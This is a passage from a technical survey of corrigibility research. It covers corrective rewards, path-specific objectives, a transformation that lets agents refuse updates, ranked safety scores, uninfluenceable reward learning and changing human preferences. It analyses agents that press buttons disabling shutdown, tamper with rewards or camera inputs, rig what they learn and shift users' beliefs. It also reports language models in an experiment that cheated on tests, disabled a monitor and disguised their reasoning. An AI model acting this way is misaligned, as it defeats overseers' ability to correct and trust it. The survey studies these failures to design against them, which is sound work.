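The same method can cover a switch from one reward function, $R$, to another, $R'$. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for a switch of this kind: the agent should want to preserve it, should not want to prevent its use, and should not want to cause its use. Armstrong and O'Rourke's agent receives a one-off corrective reward at the changeover:

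$$C = V^*(R) - V(R').$$

Here $V^*(R)$ is the most the agent could have expected under the old function, and $V(R')$ is what it expects under the new one. They prove that the agent acts optimally for $R$ before the change and for $R'$ afterwards.

Their example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later sells drinks at the bar. Half of the guests are old enough, and a guest's appearance is a correct guide two times out of three. The robot loses a point if a human check, which happens 1% of the time, finds that it made a mistake. At the bar, it earns a point for each drink it sells to a guest with a wristband. The average reward per guest is:

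| Policy at the door | Without corrective reward | With corrective reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for guests who look old enough | 0.497 | −0.0033 |
| Wristbands for everyone | 0.990 | −0.0050 |

Without the corrective reward, the robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. The corrective reward cancels the later income from the bar, leaving only the penalties for mistakes, so the robot uses people's appearance to decide who gets a wristband.

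The correction is unstable because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction. But the uncancelled part must be very small. In the concert example, the robot would go back to giving everyone a wristband if more than about 0.3% of the bar income remained uncancelled.

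### Leaving out effects through a protected variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove an unwanted incentive by leaving part of an action's effect out of the objective. They intend the method for variables they call "delicate", such as a user's political beliefs or the physical implementation of a reward function. Designers cannot easily write a reward for these variables, and an agent could harm them by acting on them deliberately.

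In a causal influence diagram with three nodes, an assistant chooses what kind of report to write ($A$), the report affects how lenient its rater is ($Z$), and the rating ($U$) is the report's quality plus the rater's leniency. The designers want the assistant to use the path $A \to U$ but not the path $A \to Z \to U$.

The path-specific objective scores each action $a$ by

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

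where $\bar a$ is a default action that the designers choose, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value that $Z$ would have had if the agent had taken it. Farquhar and his co-authors call this the "natural" value. Suppose the default is a plain report, which leaves the rater's leniency at 0:

| Report | Quality | Leniency that results | Ordinary rating | Rating with leniency held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
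| Plain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Careful | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Flattering | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

An assistant that maximizes its ordinary rating flatters the rater, but one with the path-specific objective writes a careful report. Under that objective, no path leads from the action through the rater's leniency to the utility, so by the path test from the first section, the assistant has no instrumental goal to influence leniency.

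If the protected variable is the reward rule, this approach resembles current-reward optimization, but the agent does not necessarily assume that the rule will stay as it is now. Suppose a user will correct the rule at step 60 whatever the agent does. The rule's natural value then includes the correction, so the agent can prepare for it but gains nothing by hastening or preventing it.

The assistant still changes the protected variable, since the careful report makes the rater slightly more lenient. The objective neither rewards nor discourages this change. The method therefore also requires the variable to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and his co-authors compare such a variable to a puzzle box that falls apart if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Designers can show that a variable is unstable by finding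 ordinary behaviour that damages it, but proving that one is stable is an open problem.

The calculation also requires a causal model. In the example, the designers have to know what rating the rater would have given after reading the careful report if they had been only as lenient as after the plain one. Nobody can observe this combination. Apart from effects within a single time step, experiments cannot in general determine these quantities, so designers have to compute them in a model and rely on the model being right.

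### Letting the agent refuse

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, converts an ordinary goal $G$ into a corrigible one by giving the agent a way to refuse updates and then rewarding it for not using it. The conversion has three parts:

1. Each action $a$ becomes two actions. The agent accepts any update that arrives while it carries out $a_1$ and rejects any that arrives while it carries out $a_0$.
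2. A predictor estimates $Q_G(s, a_0)$, the total reward that the agent could expect under $G$ from state $s$ if it took the rejecting version and went on pursuing $G$.
3. The agent receives this estimate as its reward for either version, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it chose to accept.

The new reward is therefore

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1],$$

where the last factor is 1 for an accepting action and 0 for a rejecting one. The agent maximizes only its next reward. It still acts with the long term in view, because the prediction covers later consequences.

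Suppose a robot gets 50 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but halfway along there is a 50% chance that a shutdown signal arrives. A detour past a button that disables the signal takes 14 steps. With $\delta = 1$, the four options have these values:

| Route | Response to updates | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
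| Direct | Reject | 40 | 40 |
| Direct | Accept | 17.5 | 41 |
| Past the button | Reject | 36 | 36 |
| Past the button | Accept | 36 | 37 |

A robot that had to accept every signal would take the detour, because 36 is more than 17.5. If the robot can refuse, it has nothing to gain from the button, and the detour only wastes four steps. Under the new reward, the direct route is still better than the detour, and the bonus makes accepting a signal better than rejecting it, so the robot takes the direct route and lets people shut it down.

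This also avoids the problem with the coin and the arm. If the agent values its options as though it will reject any shutdown signal, it expects 5 points from the coin whether or not an arm presses the button after tails, so building the arm is a waste of effort. Soares and his co-authors suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, and Hudson's predictor uses a form of it.

### What the transformation needs

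Above all, the agent must be able to reject updates without penalty. If the robot lost 10 points for rejecting a signal, the direct route with rejection would be worth 35 on average, less than the 36 for the detour, so the robot would press the button even after the transformation. In this example, the penalty has to be less than 8 points. The agent must also lose something by disabling the signal. If the button lay on the direct route and took no effort to press, the two plans would tie, and the robot might press it.

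The designers therefore have to give the agent a real, effortless way to refuse shutdown and rely on training to keep the agent from using it. This is a considerable risk if the agent learns the wrong goal.

Hudson also assumes that the original goal does not reward the agent for having a particular goal, and that the results of an action do not depend on which goal the agent has. The second assumption may fail if people can inspect the agent, but Hudson expects inspection to help corrigible agents because people will be more willing to cooperate with them. Under these assumptions, Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before the first update request, and that no other corrigible goal performs better as judged by the original goal.

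The timing of the reward gives some protection against tampering, because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. It therefore cannot raise that reward by using the action to alter its goal or its predictor. This holds even if training has led it to value the reward itself, as long as it cares only about the next one. The timing does not prevent input tampering, because the corrigible goal favours the same basic actions as the original goal. If the original goal rewarded a camera reading and covering the camera gave the highest reward, an agent with the corrigible goal would cover the camera too. People could then correct the agent if they noticed.

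The basic transformation does not ensure that agents the system creates are corrigible. An extended version also lets the agent reject updates to these other agents, and heavily penalizes it for creating an agent that is not corrigible. But the designers must be able to list the actions that create such agents. Hudson does not offer a general definition of these actions, and suggests as a stopgap counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

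### Experiments with the transformation

Hudson first tested the transformation in a gridworld with two tiles that each shut the agent down 90% of the time. One tile was an approved shutdown channel and the other was not, and each had a button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable only the unapproved tile. Over 64 training runs, agents with transformed goals accepted an approved shutdown in 89% of tests with both tiles active and in 92% with only the approved tile active, about the 90% rate at which the signal came. Standard agents did so in 6% and 8% of the same tests. Agents that had no way to refuse shutdown learned to disable the approved tile, and did so in 63% and 80% of tests.

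In the second gridworld, agents earned reward for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. Agents with transformed goals accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test worlds, compared with about 5% for standard agents. Agents that could not refuse updates mostly avoided the supervised fruit. A large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as transforming the goal when fruit was plentiful, but led to an update in only 74% of worlds when fruit was scarce.

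A third experiment gave three language models programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating.

| Average over three models | Told to pass without being caught | Same, with a way to disable the monitor | Transformed goal, with a way to disable the monitor |
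|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 92% | 87% | 92% |
| Disabled the monitor | not possible | 73% | 1% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16% | 17% | 0.1% |

The continued cheating is expected, since the transformation is meant to preserve the original goal. But the experiment is weak evidence about incentives. The prompt for the transformed goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the low rate of disabling it may only reflect obedience to that instruction. The gridworld results are better evidence because those agents learned from the transformed reward.

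### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with an argument that an agent maximizing a single reward cannot meet all five conditions in every environment. The argument uses environments with three features:

- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever
- a tampering action that fixes every later reward at more than twice the highest honest reward
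- catastrophic states that still give a positive reward

Shutdown has a value of 0, so the agent rejects it whenever it expects a higher value from continuing. Tampering yields more reward than honest work at every later step, so the agent tampers if it can. The agent also enters a catastrophic state if that is the only way to reach a sufficiently large reward.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. It covers agents that value whatever reward they will later receive, so it does not apply to current-reward agents.

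Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five scores in order of priority. The agent can carry out an action directly, ask a person for approval and wait, or switch itself off. Its total score is $\alpha_1U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5U_5$, with the weights far enough apart that no gain on a lower score justifies a violation of a higher one. The weights below are invented but satisfy the theorem if the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and the smallest measurable impact is 0.1:

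| Score | What earns the best value | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | Waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | 730 |
| $U_2$, access to the switch | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 | 700 |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | Saying nothing false | −1 or 1 | 500 |
| $U_4$, low impact | Leaving the ability to achieve other goals unchanged | −1 to 0 | 400 |
| $U_5$, the task | Doing the task well | −10 to 10 | 1 |

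An agent that acts without approval but otherwise gets the best possible scores totals −730 + 500 + 10 = −220. An agent that waits for approval but lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task totals 730 − 500 − 400 − 10 = −180. Waiting therefore scores at least 40 points more. Similar comparisons rule out lying and measurable impact.

The design avoids the first result because it scores waiting, honesty and impact directly. Using five scores would not be enough on its own, because they are still combined into a single number. The design also assumes that no action can rewrite the five scores.

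### How large an error the ranking can tolerate

In practice, the agent would have to learn the scores, and it would not plan perfectly. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the least that the agent gains by waiting, by telling the truth and by avoiding impact. The two errors are the loss from imperfect planning and the largest error in the learned total. With the weights in the table, the margins are 40, 580 and 20, and the factor in front is about 0.077. If the agent plans perfectly and its learned total is never wrong by more than 1 point, the bound on failure is 31%. Large weights keep the priorities apart, but they also magnify errors in the scores.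 The impact score has a weight of 400, so an error of just 0.0025 in that score puts the total off by 1 point.

The guarantee becomes much weaker over many decisions. For $T$ rounds and a discount factor $\gamma$, the bound contains the factor $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}$. With $\gamma = 0.3$ and ten rounds, this is more than 70,000, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny. The proof also requires a very short-sighted agent, with a discount factor below ⅓ even in the best case. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to allow larger discount factors, but clipping the task reward alone cannot work once $\gamma$ reaches ½, because the proof's allowance for losses in later rounds is then at least $2\alpha_1$, while the margin for waiting is always less than $2\alpha_1$. An agent outside these limits may still behave well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

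### Whether the ranked agent is useful

The theorem's optimal agent waits for approval every time it acts. If a job takes 10,000 actions and a person needs 10 seconds to judge each one, the approvals take about 28 hours. Designers could have the person approve whole plans instead, but the person would then have to foresee the effects of many steps at once.

Ranking impact above the task may be a greater obstacle. The weight on impact must be large enough that the smallest measurable impact outweighs the difference between the best and worst results on the task. Most useful work changes what someone can do afterwards. Building a bridge, for example, uses up steel and money that could have served other goals. Unless the impact measure ignores such ordinary effects, the agent will prefer to have its proposal turned down. If the measure ignores too much, the score no longer protects against harm.

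An agent can also satisfy the truthfulness objective fully by saying nothing, or by choosing whichever true statements are most likely to win approval. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the overseer who gives approval. Nayebi shows that a fully corrigible agent can do harm if its overseer approves everything. Nayebi's proof of a net benefit for a single decision assumes that the overseer stops actions that look worse than shutdown.

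When a task has several rounds, the proof of net benefit requires the average task score in every safe round to be at least $B$, the highest score any round can have. So every safe round must achieve the maximum, and the permitted error is then zero. The theorem therefore does not show that a realistic agent of this kind would be useful over a longer task.

### Why no general test for corrigibility exists

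An attacker might replace the five scores with something else, so people may want to check whether a modified agent is still corrigible. Nayebi proves that no program can make this check correctly for every agent and environment. For any program $P$, one can build an agent that does nothing while $P$ runs and violates corrigibility if $P$ finishes. A test that could always tell whether an agent will violate corrigibility could therefore tell whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

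Designers can still prove that a particular agent is safe, or restrict themselves to agents they can analyse. Nayebi also proves that a test is feasible if it covers only a fixed number of steps, and that the developer can let an outsider verify the result without revealing the agent's code. An attacker who knew how many steps the test covered could make the agent wait until after the last one before acting unsafely.

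## Learning the goal by a process the agent cannot influence

The designs in the last two sections let people correct an agent's goal but give the agent no reason to seek correction. An agent has such a reason if it treats the intended goal as an unknown fact and feedback only as evidence about it.

Decoupled feedback helps an agent of this kind tell good evidence from bad. A separate problem is that many procedures called "learning" let the agent steer what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out which procedures prevent this. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it, so it can optimize the feedback people give.

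### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

The agent's actions and observations over an episode form a history $h$. A learning process $\rho$ is a rule that gives a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ to each candidate reward function $R$ after each complete history. The agent scores a history by the reward function it has learned by the end, so the value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h),$$

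where $\xi$ is the agent's prior over the environments it might be in. The agent can raise this value by doing better at a given reward function, or by making it more likely that it learns an easy one.

Armstrong and his co-authors define two properties that limit the second option:

- A process is unriggable if no policy changes the reward function that the agent will learn on average. The sum $\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$ is the same for every $\pi$, and this remains true from any point in the episode onwards.
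- A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. Formally, there is a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments $\mu$, such that $P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose an agent gives 50% to each of two goals and asks someone who is right 90% of the time which is correct. It is equally likely to end up 90% sure of either goal, so its average belief in each is still 50%, as it would be for any other question.

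### A child with two parents

In the main example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points to a child who has adopted it, while medicine is worth 1 point to a child who has adopted that. The value of each question depends on what the child expects the parents to answer:

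| What the child expects | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

In the first case, the child is not really learning anything, because choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career.

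If asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever goal the child adopts, the child in the first case still asks her, because that gives 9 points and asking the father gives 1. Yet this choice is certain to be worse under both goals, since the banker's reward function gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, and the doctor's gives 0 and 1. In the other two cases, asking the mother is worth 4.5 and asking the father 5.5, so the child asks the father.

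Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a sacrifice of this kind. If the process is riggable, one can always replace the reward functions the agent is learning about with others for which its best policy does make such a sacrifice. An agent with a riggable process therefore does not necessarily make the sacrifice with the reward functions it has, but nothing in the learning process prevents it.

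An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of wanting white to win whether or not it makes the swap. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

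Armstrong and his co-authors also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average result, and therefore the same best policy, if we allow a larger set of possible environments and some artificial goals. When the parents answer independently, the uninfluenceable process assigns 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half of the doctor's if both would say banker, and half of each if they would disagree. If the mother says banker, these two cases are equally likely, so the average reward is exactly the banker's.

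Since the conversion preserves behaviour, the chess agent would still make the swap under the converted process. So a process can be formally uninfluenceable and still tie the goal to facts that have little to do with what the designers wanted.

### Inferring the intended reward directly

In direct learning, the agent works like the Bayesian agent described earlier, with the settings of the intended reward rule, $\Theta_*$, as the hidden variable. Given the data $D$ that the user provides, it chooses actions to maximize

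$$\sum_\theta P(\Theta_* = \theta \mid D)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(S_t; \theta)\Big].$$

The best-known version is a game described in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameters of the reward function. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designers do not have to program either aim.

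Everitt and colleagues analyse direct learning with a causal influence diagram in which every path from the user's data to a reward passes through the agent's later actions. The agent's only possible reason to influence the data is therefore to make it more informative. This conclusion assumes that the data, like the reward rule of a current-reward agent, is private, uninformative about how the world works and not itself a source of reward.

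In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a TI-ignoring agent would walk past a user who stood a few steps to one side. Suppose that the detour to the user takes six extra steps out of the 100, that the user always tells the truth, and that the direct learner gives probability $p$ to the goal of collecting diamonds and avoiding rocks. It compares two plans:

| Plan | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Fetch the rocks without asking | $160(1-p) - 160p = 160 - 320p$ |
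| Ask, then fetch whatever the user wants | $148(1-p) + 74p = 148 - 74p$ |

Asking is better if $p$ is above about 4.9%, so the agent makes the detour even if it is 95% sure the user wants rocks. It then fetches the diamond, for an intended return of 74. The agent has no reason to flip the switches that change the installed rule, because doing so would give it no information about what the user wants.

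### The reward function that a safe policy would have produced

The other construction starts with any learning process, however easy it is to rig, and asks what the agent would have learned if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. In each possible environment, this gives

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi^{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

Armstrong and colleagues use a message in an envelope to illustrate learning that the agent cannot influence. If an agent's goal is whatever someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself and so choose its own goal. If the goal is instead whatever someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a message, because doing so does not change what that person would have written.

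In Everitt and colleagues' gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. Once an agent has learned how the user changes the rule, it can predict that the rule would have come to reward diamonds under this policy, so it fetches the diamond straight away. This earns 80 points in the 100-step episode, even if the user stands out of the way, because the agent can predict the rule change without visiting the user.

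Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in a small grid based on the child's problem. The agent starts with the father one square to the west, the mother two squares to the east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. An agent that has not asked either parent gives each goal half weight. Under the safe policy, the agent walks to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one in the experiment.

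| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Return it expects | Return by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each either, independently | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either, but they agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

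In the first row, the ordinary learner knows what the mother will say but still walks over to ask her, because only an actual answer changes its goal. In the second row, it knows that both parents would tell it to be a doctor, so it avoids them, and its goal still gives half its weight to money. In both rows, the counterfactual agent acts on what it already knows.

These scores favour the counterfactual agent partly because its safe policy also defines the right answer. If the father were the better judge of careers, the agent would score worse in the first row. When designers choose a safe policy, they also choose whose feedback counts.

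An algebraic method can also make a process unriggable by adding a correction to the learned reward function after each action. But the resulting reward function can be an artificial mixture that nobody proposed as a goal, as in the example of the parents who answer independently.

### Getting the answer by force

Uninfluenceable learning removes an agent's motive to change what it learns about its goal, but the agent still has a motive to learn the goal sooner and may take extreme measures to do so. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates the user.

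The gridworld figures suggest how strong this motive can be. At even odds, fetching rocks without asking is worth 0 on average and asking first is worth 111, so the agent would accept a loss of almost 111 to get an answer. It would not use force if all of its candidate goals heavily penalized harming the user, but the designers would have to build that penalty into the prior themselves.

### The model of how people give feedback

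A direct learner needs its designers to supply a model of how likely people are to give each kind of feedback under each possible goal. It cannot learn this model from experience because it never observes the intended goal or reward. Designers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually take the better action but sometimes make random mistakes, with large mistakes less common than small ones.

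Such a model does not describe feedback that the agent has tampered with. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its user wants rocks, and it can persuade the user to ask for rocks whatever the user originally wanted. If its model covers persuasion, the agent knows that the user would give the same answer either way, so it stays at 50% and gains nothing by persuading. If it foresees that persuasion will work but still treats the answer as 90% reliable, it can make itself 90% sure that rocks are the goal, which makes the process riggable again.

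A poor model can also lead an agent to ignore genuine corrections. Suppose the agent starts 99% sure that the goal is rocks and believes that each correction has an independent 10% chance of being mistaken. After one correction in favour of diamonds, it gives diamonds a probability of 8%, after two 45%, and after three 88%, so it keeps fetching rocks until the third. If it believes that a mistaken user would repeat the same mistake, further corrections barely change its beliefs. If its prior gives the diamond goal no probability, no correction can persuade it. The agent is right to ignore a correction that is wrong, but the user cannot rely on it to know which corrections are wrong.

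Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, applies this to shutdown. A value learner obeys a shutdown command because the command is evidence that stopping is better. Carey constructs cases in which errors in the programmed reward functions remove this incentive, and argues for systems that would obey on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. *Human Control* (2023) proves that four conditions are together sufficient for a cooperative learner to follow shutdown requests: the agent controls the shutdown, it can infer the relevant hidden variable from what it observes, it knows everything else the person knows, and the person never requests shutdown needlessly. An agent might still obey when one of these fails. But people sometimes stop machines for no good reason, and an agent that meets both knowledge conditions has little need of a shutdown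 button.

With a counterfactual reward function, the agent can learn how users change the rule without a hand-written model of feedback, provided that the same causal mechanisms operate in the actual and imagined worlds. However, the agent may ignore a real update that would not have happened under the safe policy. For example, a user might realize that a bridge the agent is building will flood a village, and change the agent's instructions. Under a safe policy that built nothing, the user would not have made this change.

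Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with the TI-ignoring planning described earlier. The agent would still learn its goal, but it would plan as if its learning process will never change, so it would have no reason to prevent people from replacing that process. If the learning went wrong, people could install a process that always returns the present rule, which would turn the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

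It is hard to make a learning process uninfluenceable and still let people revise it later. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent cannot satisfy in some unintended way.

### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

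Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that data alone cannot supply a better model of people. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour, $\pi$, into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. A pair fits the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

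Every reward function fits, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores its input and outputs $\pi$. For example, if someone keeps carrying diamonds home, all of these explanations predict the behaviour perfectly:

- They want diamonds and plan well.
- They want to be rid of diamonds and always choose the worst possible action.
- They want nothing and carry diamonds regardless.

An assistant that wanted to help would fetch diamonds under the first explanation, throw them away under the second, and have nothing to do under the third. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards implies that if an assistant cannot rule out any reward function, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

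Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits gives $\pi$ and takes very little extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. But a program for $\pi$ also needs very little extra code to produce the explanation that the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless, so that explanation is about as simple as any can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes almost no code either, so an explanation with the person's actual preferences is about as simple as one with the exact opposite preferences.

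In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person's judgement can depend on the order of the questions. The result about opposite preferences does not depend on this last step.

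Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and an observer still needs some reason to think that people usually say what they want and not the opposite. Yet people regularly infer each other's preferences and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. A direct learner could use such assumptions too, but the designers would have to build them in.

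### When the agent can change what people want

The work above assumes that the intended goal is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences change, partly because of what the agent does. The state $\theta_t$ represents how a person judges outcomes at step $t$, and the agent's action affects both the next state of the world and $\theta_{t+1}$.

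In one example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob rates being shown them at −100 at first and at +100 once he believes them. An agent that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on every later step, so it converts him if the episode lasts at least three steps. No policy is best by both Bob's original and later preferences, so calling a policy optimal requires deciding which preferences count.

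Carroll and his co-authors compare eight ways to decide:

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or make the later person miserable |
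| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the agent | Gives up on improving that development, and can still change people badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the agent must not alter how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Permits quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the agent can do |
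| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change people |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person might come to have, each of which must rate the agent at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They compare standard training of language models on human ratings to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may have influenced them. They class the work of Everitt and colleagues under initial reward.

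The counterfactual reward function is closest to natural shifts, where an agent cannot influence the goal it is pursuing but can still change the person. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will not pursue it unless his assistant motivates him, and if he becomes a poet he will hate it. Left alone, he would have kept his ambition, so an agent that follows his natural preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, which he now values at −10 per step.

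The comparison is evidence that the problem is hard, but it does not prove that no ninth notion would work. Each weakness comes from a small invented example. The examples already assume that the agent knows everyone's possible preferences and how they change, so better learning would not remove the difficulty. The verdict also rests partly on intuition. The influence on Bob can look beneficial when a different story is attached to the same numbers, so the mathematics cannot determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that their model has no explicit way for people to express preferences about how their own preferences change, and that adding one may help. Several definitions also need a baseline of what would happen if the agent did nothing, which can be hard to specify for a system that people use every day.

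Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the same model and likewise treats alignment as underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) collects evidence that AI systems can influence people's views. In the studies it cites, messages written by language models shifted attitudes to policies about as much as messages by ordinary people did, and biased writing assistants shifted their users' opinions. Direct evidence that companies already shape preferences this way for profit is still limited. Another cited study found that conversations with a language model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob, and an agent that followed a believer's initial preferences would have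 avoided those conversations.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies this kind of lock-in by simulating many people, each with a personal assistant, in an environment that drifts and sometimes changes suddenly. Assistants with strong, fixed alignment to their users' values slowed the users' adaptation, while assistants that adjusted over time reduced the problem. The simulated people were points in an abstract space of values, so the result shows only that lock-in is possible. An assistant that keeps adjusting must also learn from people it has already influenced, which gives it another opportunity to rig what it learns.

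## Rewarding what the agent believes instead of what it observes

Current-reward optimization removes the incentive to change the reward rule, and uninfluenceable learning removes the incentive to steer how the agent learns its goal. Neither protects the rule's input. If the rule counts diamonds in a camera image, an agent with no incentive to change the rule can still get more reward by altering the image.

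The causal diagram makes this gap visible. When an agent judges imagined futures by its present rule, the path through the next rule disappears, but a path remains through $\Theta_2^O$, which relates the world to the next observation, $O_2$:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2^O \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

Everitt and colleagues examine two ways to deal with this problem. The reward rule can depend on everything the agent has seen and done, or on what the agent believes about the world.

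### Rewarding a whole history

A history-based rule has the form $R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \dots, O_t, A_t)$. Because its inputs include the agent's actions, it can withhold reward after a suspicious action even if the latest observation looks perfect.

If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based rule that avoids input tampering. A deterministic policy prescribes one action after each history, so the rule can compare every action with the prescribed one and give reward only while they all match. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, this rule would reward the agent for moving up, moving right and then stopping. If the agent visited the tile that adds a fake diamond, it would depart from that sequence and stop receiving reward.

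This is a weak result in practice, because designers who could write the rule would already have the policy and could run it. Designers want a rule that identifies when the task is finished and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to finish it. Such a rule has to use the history to determine whether the latest picture is still reliable. For example, it could ignore any diamond that appears just after the agent visits the fake-diamond tile, but only if the designers knew what the tile did.

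A history-based rule also cannot penalize an agent for replacing it, because the new rule then determines the agent's reward. Designers would still have to combine a history-based rule with one of the earlier methods.

### Utilities without a reward signal

A designer can also drop the reward signal and have the agent assign a utility directly to each possible history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work out the mathematics for AIXI, the idealized learner used in the delusion-box argument.

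They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events affect utility less and less the further in the future they are. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

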